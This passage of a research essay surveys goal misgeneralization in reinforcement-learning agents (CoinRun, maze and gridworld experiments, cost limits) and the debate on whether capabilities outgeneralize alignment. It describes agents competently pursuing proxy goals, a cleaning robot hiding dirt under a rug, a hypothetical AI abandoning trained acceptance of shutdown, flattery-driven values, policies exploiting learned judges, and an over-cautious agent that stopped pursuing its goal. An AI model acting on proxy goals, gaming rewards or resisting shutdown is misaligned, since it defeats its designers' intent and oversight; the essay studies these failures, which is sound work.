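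The agent that followed its partner did much worse. It had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated three-dimensional world, in an order that changed between episodes. It earned reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, it was sometimes accompanied by a bot that visited the spheres in the right order and could vanish partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order. Following the bot never earned reward in itself, although part of the agent's training involved predicting the bot's location.

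Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order and never vanished. The agent skilfully followed this bot around the obstacles, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This was a capability failure, and it lowered the agent's score far less than following the bot did.

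The agent's proxy goal, following its partner, was also the behaviour that kept it away from wrong spheres in training. After the shift, following the partner led the agent to them. If training had set a limit on penalties, the agent could have met that limit in training and then exceeded it after the shift through the same behaviour. Another team had built the agent to study how agents learn from one another, so nobody designed it to fail in this way.

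Tree Gridworld has no penalties, but the agent can destroy its source of reward by chopping down every tree. It earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down, on a grid that holds at most ten. The probability that a new tree appears at each step depends on how many are standing. It is about 29% with nine trees, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously, and nobody resets the environment.

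At first the agent acted at random and rarely chopped anything. As it got better at chopping, it earned more reward, until it was cutting down even the last few trees. Most copies of the environment then lost all their trees, and the agent earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop less when trees were scarce. Eventually it chopped freely only when at least seven trees were standing. In runs where trees could not regrow on an empty grid, the agent cut down every tree and could not recover.

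Shah and colleagues treat everything up to the first peak in reward as training, and describe the learned goal as chopping trees as fast as possible. The case is less clear-cut than the others, because the agent kept learning and eventually corrected itself. But when the damage began, the agent had not learned to protect the trees. It had spared them only because it was bad at chopping, so it would easily have met a limit on deforestation throughout that early period. Conditions then changed because the agent became better at chopping.

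The 2022 experiments provide little evidence of how often this failure occurs. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to show it, and they call for more systematic work on its frequency.

### The missing experiment with a cost limit

No experiment published by early October 2026 seems to combine a correct reward, a formal cost limit that the agent meets in training, a change of conditions and an identified proxy goal. Some recent work comes close, including *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026), which found that policies for managing diabetes in a simulator often met their constraints in training but violated safety requirements on new patients. This is a failure of the constraint and is not in itself evidence that the policies learned a wrong goal.

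Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, studied a cleaning robot whose reward came from a sensor that counted the squares that did not look dirty. The robot could therefore earn reward either by taking dirt to a bin or by covering it with a rug. An agent trained on this reward covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty of 2 for covering dirt and for ending an episode while still carrying dirt. An agent trained with this penalty covered none and delivered two of the four pieces.

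The experiment combines a penalty with an agent that had been doing the wrong thing, but it concerns reward hacking because the reward was wrong from the start. The layout and conditions also never changed, and the penalty was fixed instead of adjusting to enforce a limit. The penalty may not fully explain the improvement. Half of each training batch for the new agent came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, and in an earlier version that accidentally overwrote these demonstrations, the agent's performance slipped back towards the original agent's.

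Osei proves that, in this environment, the sensor's reward always equals the number of genuine deliveries plus the number of penalized events. A strict cap on those events would therefore guarantee that the reward exceeds the number of genuine deliveries by at most the cap. The guarantee holds because the penalized events include every way of raising the sensor's count without cleaning. Designers can't write such a penalty for a proxy goal they don't foresee.

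Without a direct experiment, we don't know how often proxies would arise under a cost limit, since a limit changes what an agent explores and how it learns. The claim that they could arise depends less on such an experiment. In CoinRun with a limit on deaths, for example, an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the right-hand end could take the same route past the same enemies in training, so the limit would affect both equally.

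### How researchers attribute a goal

For each agent in the Procgen games, Langosco and colleagues proposed a goal that fitted its behaviour and noted that other goals might fit too. Their formal definition rests on a test that Orseau and colleagues devised in 2018. The test compares the two explanations introduced earlier. Orseau and colleagues call a system with a goal an "agent" and one that reacts to its observations by a fixed rule a "device".

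Nobody knows in advance which goal or which rule to consider, so the test averages over many of each:

P(trajectory | agent) = Σ P(trajectory | goal R) · w(R)

P(trajectory | device) = Σ P(trajectory | rule d) · w(d)

The weights w measure how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone sees the behaviour. The same calculation also shows which goals are most likely.

Purposeful movement favours the agent explanation, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be heading for any of 256 squares, with one direct route to each. A ten-step route to one of them then has a probability of 1/256. Now suppose a device is a table that lists one of four moves for every square, and all such tables are equally likely. A route through ten different squares then has a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The route is therefore about 4,000 times more probable under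 the agent explanation, because one destination determines all ten moves, while ten separate table entries would each have to match the route.

Langosco and colleagues ran the test on four kinds of path through a 20-by-20 grid. Their devices were simpler than the table in the example and reacted only to the type of square in front of them. The results table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

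| Path through the grid | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start, unless it meets the route it knows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

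As intended, the test classed the path to the old position as goal-directed, with the agent explanation about eight million times more probable, and classed the wandering path as a device. But the researchers generated all four kinds of path by rule to imitate each type of behaviour, and they did not apply the test to the trained Procgen agents in the grid experiment. People attributed goals to those agents using their own judgement and some follow-up experiments.

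The test would be hard to apply to them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues had also tried their method only in small gridworlds.

Shah and colleagues avoid these calculations because their definition depends only on whether the policy already does well at the task corresponding to a goal. Several goals can therefore be consistent with the same behaviour. In CoinRun, for example, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level both fit the agent's behaviour until the coin is moved.

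This definition could easily be too broad, since any behaviour is the best way to achieve something. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues therefore require a nontrivial task on which the agent scores close to the maximum, but they let the researcher decide what counts as trivial. The definition is easier to apply than the agents-and-devices test, but two researchers could disagree about cases like Monster Gridworld, where the agent divided its effort between shields and apples.

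### Is "goal" too strong a word?

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that anyone can ever objectively attribute goals to a system. The agents-and-devices test and the definition that Shah and colleagues use both draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, roughly, whether a system is a goal-directed agent is not a fact independent of an observer, and people can only say how well that description fits its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure based on how well one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function.

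In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such measures show only how well a model fits, not whether the system has a goal. The main difficulty they raise is how finely to describe the goal. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it is always possible to add another condition that the observations don't settle. They also argue that the calculation becomes intractable once two agents react to each other, as when two mice compete for the same cheese.

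It is hard to identify exactly what goal the agent learned in CoinRun. It might be heading for the end of the level, heading for the wall there, or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested some of these possibilities by making the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which suggests that the wall was not its goal. More experiments could rule out more possible goals, but never all of them. Researchers can still establish that the agent learned something other than the intended goal without knowing exactly what it learned, because they only have to show that it was not after the coin.

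In some cases, "habit" seems a better word than "goal". The CoinRun agent's behaviour amounts to moving right while dodging whatever is in the way. Shah and colleagues gave a large language model ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknowns, in which the computer asked for both values before answering. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering, but this looks like an ordinary habit applied where no question was needed.

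The maze agent's behavior is harder to describe as habit. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the top right five-by-five region of the maze. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the path forked, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, and it was more likely to go there when the cheese was near.

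In a layer about halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (grids of internal values) that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The researchers could often send the agent to a location they chose by changing just one of the more than 32,000 values in the layer.

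A memorized route could not be redirected like this. The network used the cheese's location to choose its path, yet in other mazes it walked past the cheese towards the corner. These results support describing the network as having goals, but they complicate the claim that it simply learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that it pursues several goals, depending on the context. Their network had trained with the cheese in somewhat varied positions, so its high success rate doesn't contradict the result for agents that had only ever found cheese in the corner itself.

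*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to examine the internals of more capable systems too. A system with the wrong goal may behave well because good behaviour happens to serve that goal, so as systems improve, a system's success alone becomes weaker evidence that its goal is right. According to the paper, however, the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems is so far limited and often anecdotal.

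Agents also choose consistently, which further supports the word "goal". In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then offered them every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, including some with new shapes and colours. They gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would tend to choose the higher-scoring one. After fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs, they could predict with almost 90% accuracy which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The training did not require this consistency, and agents that were merely confused by unfamiliar objects would not have shown it.

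These agents' choices generally depended more on shape than on colour, unlike those of the agent that chose the yellow gem. This difference is another reason not to generalize from the yellow-gem result. Brown and Young used one network design and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent with one random seed. They argue that the large number of training procedures makes up for the single seeds, but the yellow-gem experiments suggest that seeds can matter a good deal.

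Most of the argument doesn't depend on the word "goal". The argument from equal trajectories doesn't refer to goals, and the theorem about rare distinguishing levels uses the proxy only as a second reward function for scoring policies. We could also describe the experiments without the word, by saying that agents met every training constraint, moved competently through new levels and failed to do what the reward had specified.

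Whether an agent has a goal or only a habit affects what we should expect it to do next. We should expect an agent with only a habit to fail when circumstances change enough, but an agent with the goal of reaching the corner to find another way when its usual route is blocked, and to reach the corner more reliably as its skills improve. The claim that a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one depends on this flexibility. The maze agents have some of it, since they find their way through mazes they have never seen. None of the 2022 experiments tested whether an agent would remove an obstacle to its proxy goal or resist an attempt to correct it, so predictions of that kind need other support.

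## What decides which goal is learned

Experiments with small agents suggest that when the training reward doesn't distinguish between two goals, which one the agent learns depends on how varied the training levels are, which features the network picks up most easily, and the order of training. The effect of a cost limit on which goal is learned is mostly inferred.

### Two necessary conditions

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization has two prerequisites. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. If training is too uniform, the agent tends to memorize a sequence of moves and fails when something changes. Second, a proxy must correlate with the intended reward in training but stop correlating with it when the environment changes. Without such a proxy, an agent that does well in training has no wrong goal to pursue competently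 later.

Both conditions are easy to meet, since most real tasks need varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Even when both are met, an agent might still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns also depends on what varies in training. The coin-game levels had different layouts, but the coin was always in the same place. Adding more levels of that kind would improve an agent's skills without giving it any reason to prefer the coin.

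Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that their agents had kept their skills. Under nearly every mix of training levels, the agents did well in levels where both goals called for the same behaviour. In levels where the goals called for different behaviour, the agents that did badly on the intended goal did well on the proxy, although training had never used the proxy as a reward.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal correlates imperfectly with the intended one in training. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size. Agents trained with larger regions did better in tests where the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large.

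### Why a proxy may win

Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to be easier to learn than the intended goal if it uses simpler features, or features that the network's design favours. For example, an agent can run right without learning to recognize a coin. A proxy may also be easier to learn because it is denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. In the game with keys and chests, picking up keys was a denser goal than opening chests. Picking up a key was probably reinforced before any chest opened, because the agent's estimate of future reward rose as soon as it had a key.

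An agent may learn a proxy for the intended goal, much as evolution selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. A 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. For such an agent, learning the proxy first may be an efficient way to start.

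These are expectations rather than measurements. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give the preference for simplicity a mathematical form. They analyse an idealized learner that considers all possible policies and gradually shifts its weight towards those with low regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible return. For a group of similar policies, they derive a score that is approximately

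F = n · G + K · log n

Here n is the number of episodes seen, G is the group's regret, and K is its complexity. K is low if many different settings of the network's weights produce nearly the same result. The learner favours the group with the lowest F. Since n grows much faster than log n, complexity can matter more at first, but regret always wins in the end. The learner switches from a simple proxy to a more complex intended goal when

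n / log n = (K of intended goal − K of proxy) / (G of proxy − G of intended goal)

Suppose the difference in complexity is 20, and pursuing the proxy loses half the return in every level that distinguishes the goals. If such levels make up 10% of training, the difference in regret is 0.05 and the learner switches after about 3,200 episodes. If they make up 1%, it switches after about 43,000. If they never occur, the regrets are equal and it never switches. The theorem about rare distinguishing levels shows that a learner can still pursue the proxy after training, and this formula suggests how long a preference for simplicity might delay the switch.

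Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction in an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. In the run they illustrate, the agent first moved up or left at random. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply while the estimated complexity rose. The agent went through a corner-seeking phase even though the cheese was usually somewhere else, and stopping training during that phase would have produced an agent that sought the corner.

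This may explain why longer training made some of the maze agents slightly more robust. But Elliott and colleagues have not proved that ordinary training behaves like their idealized learner, and they acknowledge that the learner's starting assumptions could delay or prevent a switch.

### How one agent can hold two proxies

The agents in the coin game had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that predicted how much more reward the agent would collect. During training, the algorithm compared the outcome of each action with the critic's prediction. If the outcome was better than predicted, the actor became more likely to choose that action again. After training, the actor chose actions without the critic.

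Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's reward predictions over 950 images from different stages of the game's levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A critic that had learned that the reward depended on the coin would have predicted little reward at an end wall with no coin. The researchers also traced which pixels most influenced the predictions. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, although this method couldn't show that the coin had no influence.

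The permeable wall described earlier made it possible to compare the actor with the critic. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the actor had been seeking what the critic rated most highly, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it always carried on through. The critic had apparently learned "reach the wall", while the actor had learned "move right".

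The same training run could teach the critic to value the end wall and the actor to move right because the two had different tasks. The critic had to predict when reward was near, and the end wall was a reliable sign. The actor had to choose a button, and "right" was nearly always a good choice. In training, moving right led to the wall and the wall was next to the coin, so neither part made mistakes that would have forced it to match the other.

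Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar specialisation inside the networks. They trained agents on Procgen games and compared those with separate actor and critic networks to those whose actor and critic shared one network for processing images. Compared with the shared network, the separate actor network held 20% less information about which training level the agent was in and 23% more about which action the agent had taken between two moments. The separate critic network held 35% more information about the level and 48% less about the action.

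One example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only has to accept or reject the current part, while the critic has to predict all the remaining reward, which also depends on how many parts are left. These measurements show that the two tasks favour different information, but they don't directly explain the coin-game agent's behaviour, because its actor and critic shared most of their network and had separate layers only at the top.

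A critic only makes predictions, so it is a little misleading to say that it has a goal. Its errors can still affect behaviour in an agent that plans by choosing whatever its critic rates most highly. If that critic rated the wall most highly, the agent would go to the wall. In an agent like the one in the coin game, as Langosco and colleagues point out, the critic's predictions could be entirely correct while the actor still pursued a proxy. Inspecting the critic is therefore not a reliable way to predict what such an agent will do.

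### How earlier training shapes later goals

Many agents train on several tasks in turn, and an early task can affect what the agent learns from a later one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measured this effect in eight-by-eight mazes. Each training stage had one goal object, such as a red cross, which had one of three colours and one of four shapes. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

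Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, for three million steps. They then trained copies of these agents, each on one of eight second goals, which produced 96 agents trained in two stages. For another 190 agents, at least some of the training mazes contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. They tested every agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 pairs of the 24 objects mentioned earlier, and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

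As with the yellow line, the reward fitted either feature of the goal, and the agent's choices in the test mazes showed which one it depended on. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Of all the features, crosses influenced the agents' choices most and black influenced them least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

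Preferences learned in the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross was still drawn to blue objects and to diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross became more attracted to red, but much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on a red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably.

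To predict these preferences from an agent's training history, Brown and Young built a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. The higher the value, the more likely the agent is to go to the object. The model simulates each training stage by raising the goal's value towards a target, and the more noticeable feature receives more of the increase. If we ignore the possibility that the agent confuses one feature with another, the rule for each of the goal's two features is

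new value = old value + (k / (k_colour + k_shape)) · (target − current value of the goal)

where k is the strength of the feature in question. The strengths that the researchers estimated from their data were about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses. With a target of 1 and starting values of zero, the rule gives these results:

| Training history | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
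|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.56 because it is red. That leaves only 0.44 to gain, so the cross shape ends up with 0.29 instead of 0.66. The value of diamonds stays at 0.44 because no diamonds appear in the second stage. Psychologists have long observed a similar effect in animals, called blocking, and Brown and Young drew on a classic model of it.

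The full model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million. Brown and Young scored its predictions by their divergence from the agents' actual choices, where zero would be perfect. On held-out training histories, the full model scored 0.153, compared with 0.368 for predicting every outcome with equal probability. A version that used only the last training stage scored 0.207, so the earlier stage clearly mattered. A version that used both goals but not their order scored 0.155, almost as well as the full model, so the effects of order were real but explained little of the overall variation.

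The model also predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 88% of the pairs where the agent had a clear preference. This fell to 79% in a comparison that left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model. In a harder test, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and used it to predict the choices of two-stage agents. It scored 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities (lower is better).

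Success in such simple mazes doesn't show that the method would work for more complex agents, whose goals might not be sums of separate features. But the results give reason to doubt that a final stage of training on the intended goal will replace whatever the agent learned before. If an earlier preference already earns most of the new reward, the new training puts little pressure on the agent to learn anything else.

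### What a constraint does to the choice

A cost limit excludes proxies that cause too much measured harm in training. It might also speed up the change to the intended goal, because an adjustable penalty puts a proxy that causes measured harm at a greater disadvantage.

In the case above, 1% of levels distinguish the goals and the switch comes after about 43,000 episodes. If pursuing the proxy also causes one collision in each of those levels and the multiplier is 2, the proxy's disadvantage grows from 0.005 to 0.025, and the formula puts the switch at about 7,100 episodes. This estimate is an inference from the work of Elliott and colleagues, whose theory doesn't include cost limits or a multiplier that changes during training. The effect disappears when the constraint is slack.

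A constraint might also change which features the agent relies on. In the model that Brown and Young fitted, a distractor that shares the goal's colour makes the agent learn more from the goal's shape, because going to the wrong object of that colour earns nothing. A hazard that shared the goal's colour might have the same effect. But if a robot with a camera earned reward for green apples and incurred a cost for red bombs, the cost would not distinguish "seek apples" from "seek green things". To separate these goals, the designers would need to include green bombs or red apples. No experiment seems to have tested this effect with a cost limit.

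A constraint can keep the agent away from the states that would have distinguished two goals. This is most likely when the agent must stay safe throughout training, a requirement that *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) calls safe exploration. Such an agent can't find out what is in a dangerous area by entering it.

In several studies, safety measures restricted where agents went. In a grid experiment in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an agent under the strictest safety setting did not move east, where the bonuses for exploring were much higher, but it did under a looser setting. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports a similar effect in a task where an agent moves a cart to a chosen position while balancing a pole. A separate safety policy took over in situations it classified as risky,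 and it tended to stop the agent from reaching goals near the edges of the track.

Even without a strict rule, penalties can teach an agent to stay safe instead of reaching its goal. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained agents to cross a small island without entering the water. Entering the water ended the episode with a penalty. Early failures led one agent to expect low reward everywhere. It soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start, so it stayed out of the water but rarely reached the goal.

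When the agent's input also included each square's distance from the water, the agent explored much more of the island and learned the best route. Its excessive caution had therefore come from poor estimates of risk as well as from the penalty. A constraint may restrict exploration much less if the agent can accurately tell which places are dangerous.

Designers would easily notice the agent that stayed near the start, because it earned so little reward. A proxy would be harder to detect if the agent could earn a good score within the area it could safely explore. Suppose cheese usually lies in the corner of a maze but sometimes beside a hazard, where a cautious safety filter keeps the agent from approaching it. The agent never receives the reward that would teach it to seek cheese outside the corner. If the designers remove the filter after training, or make it more accurate, the agent may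 ignore cheese it could now reach safely.

Research on how agents learn misleading correlations makes this worry more plausible. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) describes a method that learns a causal model from the agent's experience, rewards the agent for behaviour likely to expose the model's mistakes, and retrains the model on the results. *ReCCoVER* (2022) mentions an earlier method that forces agents to visit states that challenge the correlations they may have learned. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) uses extra exploration during training to help agents succeed in unfamiliar situations. If some of the most informative states are also unsafe, a safety constraint would rule out some of the exploration these methods use.

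Exploration matters less when designers can choose where episodes begin. They could place the agent next to cheese in many parts of the maze, so that it learned to value cheese without crossing hazards. A simulator would also let it make mistakes without real harm, but the goals would have to lead to different behavior in the same situations in the simulator as in the real environment.

These studies measured safety, reward and how widely the agents explored. They did not set out to compare the goals that agents learned with and without a constraint. To test this directly, researchers could train two groups of agents on the same mazes, one group under a cost limit, until both earned similar rewards. They would record which states each group visited during training, then move the cheese and count how often each group went to the old location.

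## Do safety constraints generalize like capabilities or like goals? The arguments

An agent trained under a cost limit learns to avoid certain events as well as to pursue a goal. When conditions change, it might keep avoiding those events, as the CoinRun agent kept dodging enemies, or it might stop, as that agent stopped pursuing the coin. Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree about whether skills or values carry over better to unfamiliar conditions. They mostly discuss systems far more capable than a maze agent, and they seldom mention cost limits. Their arguments still apply to constraints, but different arguments apply to different parts of keeping one.

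### Recognition, ability and priority

Suppose a warehouse robot must not drive through spills. It has to recognize a spill, be able to steer around it or stop in time, and prioritize avoiding it over the reward for a quick delivery. Recognizing spills and controlling its movement resemble capabilities because they are useful for almost any purpose, even hitting every spill. The priority resembles a goal because it determines what the robot uses those skills for.

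Let r be the probability that the robot recognizes a spill, a the probability that it can avoid a spill it has recognized, and p the probability that it chooses to do so when it can. Leaving luck aside,

P(robot avoids the spill) = r · a · p

If all three are 0.99, the robot avoids about 97% of spills. If a change in conditions lowers any one of them to 0.5, it avoids only 49%, and we can't tell from the number of violations which one fell. The diabetes policies that broke safety requirements on new patients could have failed in any of these ways.

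If constraints generalize like capabilities, the robot should violate them clumsily after a shift, such as by braking too late or turning too wide. If they generalize like goals, it should drive skilfully through the spill because that is the quickest route. But a robot that doesn't recognize a spill under new lighting will also drive through it smoothly, so a better test is to change how much reward the robot gives up by avoiding the spill.

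| What fails after the shift | Where the robot hits spills | Effect of making the detour longer but no harder to drive |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Where spills look unfamiliar | Little change |
| Ability | Where it must brake or turn sharply | Little change |
| Priority | Where avoiding them delays a delivery | More hits |

Training with an adjustable penalty may teach the agent to weigh cost against return at a fixed rate instead of keeping cost under a limit. The delivery robot described earlier had a fast route (return 10, expected cost 4) and a slow one (return 6, expected cost 1), and at the best solution the penalty was 4/3 per unit of cost. Suppose the trained robot keeps applying that penalty, but the return on the fast route rises to 12. After the penalty, the fast route is worth 12 − 4 · (4/3), or about 6.7, and the slow one about 4.7. The robot now always takes the fast route,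 so its expected cost is 4, twice the limit.

During training, the multiplier would have risen until this robot satisfied its limit again, but the multiplier is part of the training algorithm and stops adjusting when training ends. A constraint can therefore fail after a shift even if recognition, ability and the learned priority all carry over perfectly.

### The case that capabilities carry over further

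Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022) that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He compares good capabilities to an attractor well, a valley that many different starting points lead into, because many different training tasks lead an AI system to the same accurate and useful ways of thinking. But those ways of thinking don't determine what the system will use them for, and he sees no comparable valley around the goals its designers prefer.

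Soares's main illustration is an imaginary company called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. It teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game, so that operators will be able to shut them down. It also teaches them not to strip-mine in Minecraft, so that they will have little impact on their surroundings, and not to convince themselves that bad situations are unlikely. The training appears to work, but Soares then supposes that the systems' capabilities suddenly extend far beyond their training conditions. He expects the training against wishful thinking to keep working and the training to accept shutdown to fail.

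Overcoming wishful thinking makes a system better at recognizing what is true, which helps it pursue whatever goal it has. Constraints such as accepting shutdown or leaving ore in the ground interfere with almost any goal. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable system would therefore have a reason to abandon these constraints, whatever its goal. This goes further than the argument that training leaves the goal undetermined, because it implies that growing capability will work against the specific constraints that obstruct many different goals.

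His evidence is mostly the analogy with evolution mentioned earlier. Humans became intelligent enough to build rockets, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of leaving descendants, and they invented condoms. This is a single case, and Soares acknowledges that human designers, unlike natural selection, can foresee problems and correct them. He also concedes that people who doubt his view now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared.

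Lucius Bushnaq described the mechanism in more detail in *Some Reasons Alignment Doesn't Generalise Well*, an August 2026 post he wrote at the AI company Goodfire. He argues that nearly any training makes a system more capable, even if the designers get it wrong. If they meant to train a model to memorize weather data but accidentally gave it the Spanish Wikipedia, it would still learn a lot. Teaching values takes much more precision, because only feedback about those particular values helps.

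Bushnaq also argues that capable agents correct their own mistakes but not their own values. Suppose a quirk in the training data has taught a model that the answers to logarithm problems usually start with the digit 2. When the model later uses a logarithm to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the error and learn to distrust its habit. Now suppose that training meant to teach niceness has also rewarded flattery, and that the model has come to value making people dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but no failed simulation will show that the desire is a mistake, and the model can only judge it by its other desires.

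The flattery example involves a misspecified reward, and specifying it correctly would remove that source of bad values. The point about correction still applies when the reward and cost are right. A robot that overestimates its tyres' grip finds out when it skids, and it has a reason to correct the estimate whatever its goal. But if it cares too little about spills, it gets no such feedback, because its parcels still arrive.

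An agent can only correct itself in this way if it notices its errors and changes its behaviour in response. The agents that Langosco and colleagues tested could not do that, because they had no memory of earlier images and did not learn during the tests. Their skills therefore lasted only because their training had been so varied. For agents like these, the world can correct beliefs only during training.

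Another argument for the same side is that general intelligence, or the workings of the world, may have a shorter description than human values do. If so, and if training favours simple solutions, it will tend to produce competence before the right values. This argument applies to a constraint like "do no damage", which depends on many facts about what people value, but not to one like "stay off the red squares", which is shorter than any account of how to solve a maze.

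### The case that judgement carries over further

Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) takes the opposite view. It starts from a conjecture in a paper about training language models on human feedback, that the reward model usually generalizes better than the language model it trains. The reward model learns to predict people's judgements of the language model's answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

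Millidge thinks this is part of a general pattern in which judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, reward models are often a small component added to a much larger network. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, even in situations new to them. He also argues that language models need almost no extra training to learn about human values, because people write so much about those values.

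That last argument applies less well to agents that learn from scratch. A maze agent has not been trained on text, so it learns about hazards only from the cost signal and what it encounters. If its judgement of hazards generalizes well, this will be because it was trained on many kinds of hazard.

His argument about uncertainty applies to constraints more directly. An agent that isn't sure whether something is bad can assume that it is, and will usually do fine. An agent that isn't sure how to achieve something has no equally simple rule to follow. If the warehouse robot treats every strange patch of floor as a spill, it will hit few spills in a new warehouse, even if it can't tell most of them from shadows.

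This rule works only if the agent has a safe alternative. A car on a foggy motorway, for example, can't safely brake for every dark shape. The agent also has to recognize when it is unsure, and a neural network can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike any it was trained on. Caution can also reduce reward, and an agent can be too cautious, like the one that paced back and forth near the start of its island. Still, Millidge has identified an advantage that constraints with a safe default have over skills and goals.

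Millidge's other arguments mostly concern a system's ability to judge outcomes. A system that judges them well knows which ones people would call bad, but Soares doesn't dispute that AI systems will know this. He is worried about what they will want, so he says that a language model's good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way. Millidge admits that he doesn't completely understand how training instils values in an agent that acts partly from learned habit and partly by planning, though he considers it trivial to make a planning agent plan for a chosen value, since the designers can have it score its plans by that value.

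The same distinction exists in constrained reinforcement learning. Many algorithms train a second critic to predict future cost, just as the ordinary critic predicts future reward. If the trained agent acts without its critics, as the CoinRun agent did, the cost critic could correctly predict a high cost for every hazard in a new environment and still not prevent any violations. A planner that rejected any plan with a high predicted cost would use those predictions.

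Even then, Millidge warns, a policy that optimizes directly against a learned judge may find cases that the judge gets wrong. Suppose a cost predictor wrongly approves one unsafe plan in a thousand, its errors are independent, and unsafe plans earn more reward than safe ones, so that the agent chooses any that gets through. If the agent considers 10 unsafe plans, the chance that at least one gets through is

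1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

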